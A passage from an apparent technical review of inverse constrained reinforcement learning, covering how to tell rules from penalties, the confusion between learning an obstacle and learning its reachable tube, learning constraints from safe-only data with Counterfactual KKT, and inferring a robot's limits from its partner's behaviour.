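The car that stopped at 5 metres, 3 metres behind the lead car, revealed the required gap only because the observer knew that its driver wanted to be at 10. If the goal is unknown, the driver may have wanted to be at 5 all along. The two explanations are mathematically interchangeable. Under the 3-metre rule, the multiplier was 10. Replace the rule with a charge of 10 for each metre further forward, and the driver's cost becomes

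(x − 10)² + 10x = (x − 5)² + 75,

which is the cost of a driver who wants to be at 5, plus a constant.

The driver might also simply like a 3-metre gap. Moving the lead car separates the three explanations.

| Lead car's position | 3-metre rule, goal 10 | No rule, goal 5 | No rule, likes a 3-metre gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the recording) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 17 |

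This ambiguity is why inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as known, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the mirror image, in which the observer knows the constraint and has to infer the reward. They assume that the agent's objective also favours some randomness, which gives it a single best policy. Under mild conditions, an agent that obeys a limit on its average safety cost c then behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward

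r(s, a) − ξ · c(s, a),

where ξ is the constraint's multiplier. This is the same exchange as in the car example.

The smallest example has two actions, which we can think of as driving in a slow lane or a fast lane. A rule allows the fast lane at most 75 percent of the time, and the true reward is 2 units higher for the fast lane than for the slow lane.

| Extra reward for the fast lane | Rule | Use of the fast lane | Use if the rule ends |
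|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | at most 75% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | at most 75% | 75% | 99% |
| 1.1 | none | 75% | 75% |

An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the extra reward is at least 1.1. If no constraint were active, the observer could infer the reward up to "potential shaping", which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, without changing the best policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an active constraint generally adds further ambiguity, because a higher reward for whatever the constraint limits would produce the same behaviour.

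They also prove that a learned reward is certain to predict behaviour under new dynamics and arbitrary new limits only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. More recordings don't remove this requirement. With ten reward features between −1 and 1, their bound guarantees that about 19,000 sufficiently long recordings are enough to get within 0.1 of the expert's performance with 95 percent confidence, but only under the original dynamics and limits.

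They address this by restricting the reward in advance to a weighted sum of features. If no combination of these features can reproduce potential shaping or the safety cost, the observer can recover the reward exactly. In the two-lane example, no useful set of features meets this condition, because shaping and the safety cost together can already reproduce any reward. The observer would instead have to watch the same driver under a different limit. If the limit were 80 percent, the driver with a true extra reward of 2 would use the fast lane 80 percent of the time, while the driver with an extra reward of 1.1 and no limit would still use it 75 percent of the time.

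If a rule and a penalty are interchangeable, an observer may not need special methods for learning constraints. According to Qadri and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth shows that, for certain kinds of constraint and a single task, constraint learning reduces to ordinary reward learning, which is easier to implement. That is a good reason to use reward learning if the task won't change.

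Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had already identified two problems with ignoring the constraints: the family of rewards must be flexible enough to reproduce their effects, and the learned reward may fail once the constraints no longer apply. In the car example, ignoring the constraint can lead to a badly wrong prediction. If the driver next wants to be at 14, an observer who kept the penalty of 10 per metre would predict a stop at 9, a metre beyond the lead car's position, but a driver following the 3-metre rule would still stop at 5.

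### The obstacle or the point of no return

An observer who knows the reward may still learn the backward reachable tube instead of the obstacle itself. The tube contains the obstacle and every state from which the vehicle is no longer guaranteed to avoid it. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert has the same optimal policies whether it must avoid the tube or only the obstacle, so the observer can't tell from the expert's trajectories which constraint applied.

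The researchers also prove that an idealised form of inverse constraint learning marks exactly the tube as unsafe. It first trains a policy with no constraint, then scores each state s by comparing how often that policy and the expert visit it:

score(s) = log(learner's visits to s / expert's visits to s).

The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. The proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, because the method would also mark safe states as unsafe if the expert never visited them. This assumption is more realistic when the demonstrations cover many different tasks.

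To test the result, Qadri and colleagues simulated two vehicles driving around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them at up to 0.6 units per second along each axis. The agile vehicle could reverse at 0.9 and the other at only 0.1. From about 200 tasks for each vehicle, the program learned regions that resembled the tubes they had computed separately. The agile vehicle's tube was close to the obstacle. They suggest that constraint learning seemed to recover the obstacle in earlier work because that work often used agile systems.

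When another vehicle uses the learned region, the result depends on how that vehicle's planner checks the region. At 20 metres per second, the car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50.

| Constraint learned from | Used by | Distance required by checking only the current state | Distance required by checking the whole plan | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Lorry | 25 m | 50 m | 50 m |
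| Lorry | Car | 50 m | 50 m | 25 m |

A check of the current state wrongly classifies the lorry as safe at 30 metres, but a planner that simulates the lorry's braking would detect the mistake. When the lorry has slowed to 16 metres per second, it has 12 metres left. Even the car would need 16 metres to stop from that speed, so the lorry has entered the car's forbidden region.

A car that uses the constraint learned from the lorry keeps twice the distance it needs. Qadri and colleagues prove that an agile vehicle will generally be too cautious if it uses a constraint learned from a less agile one. They expect a less agile vehicle to be too cautious as well if it uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, but that doesn't follow if the more agile vehicle can do everything the other can. Any motion that keeps the lorry safe would also keep the car safe, so it never enters the car's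 tube, and the car's constraint doesn't rule it out.

They propose learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid. With the car and the lorry, this still forbids the last 25 metres before the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The shared forbidden region shrinks to the obstacle itself only if, from every state outside the obstacle, at least one of the vehicles could still avoid hitting it. Recordings of vehicles moving very slowly near the obstacle would also help, because they need almost no distance to stop.

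When both vehicles are moving, the learned region depends on how well both can brake. Two such cars approaching head-on, each at 20 metres per second, need 50 metres between them if both brake, but a car and a lorry need 75. An observer who learned the constraint from pairs of cars can't assume it also applies to a car meeting a lorry.

### Learning what is unsafe from safe recordings

Demonstrations that obey the rule contain no examples of breaking it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) creates such examples in a learned model, so no robot has to try anything dangerous. The method, called Counterfactual KKT, represents the constraint as a neural network and has four main steps:

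1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random changes to its actions and use the model to predict the resulting motion.
3. Keep the alternative if its reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come, is higher than that of the original actions in the same model.
4. Train the network to score the demonstrations as safe and the alternatives it kept as unsafe on average.

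The driver who wanted to be at 10 but stopped at 5 could have lowered the cost from 25 to 20.25 by stopping at 5.5, so the method would keep that alternative. Step 3 needs the estimate of future reward because a short stretch can be misleading. For example, a car that brakes late gains time over the next second but may then be unable to stop.

The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, every alternative kept in step 3 breaks the rule somewhere. Otherwise the expert could have followed that alternative, continued optimally from its end and collected more reward than in the recording. The proof assumes that the expert is globally optimal, the dynamics model is exact and the observer knows the value of the best safe continuation from every state. The team doesn't expect real data to meet these conditions exactly.

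With exact values, step 3 could also help separate the obstacle from the tube around it. A state with no safe continuation would have a value of minus infinity, so the method would discard any alternative that ended there. But the team estimates these values from expert trajectories, which never reach such states, so the estimate may miss them. Step 4 makes the boundary even less precise because it raises the average score of a whole alternative, including any safe states at its beginning. The team reports that a substantial fraction of the states in the alternatives it kept were actually unsafe.

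The method scores the demonstrations with an approximation of the KKT conditions. It treats each time step separately and bounds the multipliers, because training with the full conditions was numerically unstable. It therefore doesn't produce a guaranteed safe set like the one Zhang and colleagues obtain from exact equilibria.

The table compares the method on four simulated mazes with ICSDICE, the offline method that also needs possibly unsafe recordings. Overlap is the area shared by the learned and true unsafe regions, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Violations are the share of time steps that a robot planning with the learned map spent in the true unsafe region.

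| Maze | Overlap, ICSDICE | Overlap, new method | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, new method | Violations, true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Even with the true map, the robot sometimes cut corners. The new method's average overlap was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. For both methods, the team marked the highest-scoring 15 percent of each map as unsafe, so the overlap measures how well each method located the unsafe region but not how well it estimated the region's size.

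On five simulated robots with many more state variables, the new method reduced violations by between 34.6 and 96.8 percent compared with ICSDICE. The walking robot BlockedAnt broke its constraint in 15 of every 1,000 steps with the new method and 82 with ICSDICE. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 recorded steps, while ICSDICE also used another 200,000 from the possibly unsafe policies. These are large improvements for a method that learns only from safe behaviour, but BlockedAnt's violation rate would still be far too high if the constraint were meant to prevent collisions.

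The method also depends on knowing the reward. If the driver wanted to be at 5, an observer who assumed a goal of 10 would wrongly mark 5.5 as forbidden. All the tests involved single agents. With several agents, the observer could change one agent's actions and hold the others' recorded motion fixed, as in the definition of a local Nash equilibrium.

### What the other robot's behaviour adds

A partner's behaviour can provide evidence about a robot's constraints that the robot's own motion doesn't. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a helper robot watches two others carry an object together. One of them has an unknown physical limit, such as a joint that turns only slowly. The helper then takes over from the unrestricted robot and has to carry an object around obstacles with the limited one. The helper infers a limit on one robot's own actions rather than a distance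 rule, but it still has to distinguish what the robot couldn't do from what it had no reason to do.

Suppose two robots push a load of unknown weight and divide the effort equally when they can. One pushes with a force of 3. If the other also pushes with 3, there is no sign of a limit. If the other pushes with 7, the first probably can't push harder. An observer who sees only the first robot can't tell these cases apart.

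Ye and colleagues assume, much as maximum-entropy methods do, that the probability of an action a is proportional to

exp(expected score of a / τ),

where a smaller τ means fewer poor choices. The expected score depends on what the partner is likely to do, so a limit on one robot changes the predicted behaviour of both. For each possible limit, the program measures how well these predictions fit both robots' recorded actions. It compares 2,665 possible limits for two agents carrying a rod in the plane, 172 for a pair of fixed robot arms and 475 for a pair of arms on mobile bases. For the arms, exact calculation would take too long, so neural networks estimate the fit.

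The researchers also trained a version using observations of only the limited robot. The table gives the average error, the proportion of the constraint's entries that the program got wrong.

| Demonstrations | Rod: one agent | Rod: both | Fixed arms: one | Fixed arms: both | Mobile arms: one | Mobile arms: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.201 | 0.190 |
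| 2 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.148 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

For the fixed arms, observing both robots instead of one roughly halved the error, regardless of the number of demonstrations. For the rod, it helped only with one or two demonstrations. For the mobile arms, most of the improvement came from extra demonstrations. Going from one demonstration to eight reduced the error from 0.190 to 0.009 when both robots were observed, and from 0.201 to 0.042 when only one was. With a single demonstration, the difference between observing one robot and observing both was much smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

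The inferred limits were accurate enough to be useful. On new tasks with obstacles, a helper using them succeeded in 92.6 percent of runs with the rod, 85.2 percent with the fixed arms and 63.0 percent with the mobile arms. A helper given the true limits succeeded in 96.3, 88.9 and 70.4 percent, respectively, and one that ignored the limits succeeded in 51.9, 0 and 25.9 percent.

These results come from simulations under favourable conditions. The researchers generated the demonstrations with the same model of behaviour that the helper used to interpret them, and the helper knew the goals, the dynamics and a finite list of possible limits. They also chose demonstration tasks that required a range of motions, so that different limits would affect the behaviour. Observing both robots doesn't help identify a limit that neither of them ever has to work around. In the earlier example, one agent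 needed 1 metre of separation but its partner kept 2, so the observer couldn't infer the 1 metre limit even though it saw everything both agents did.
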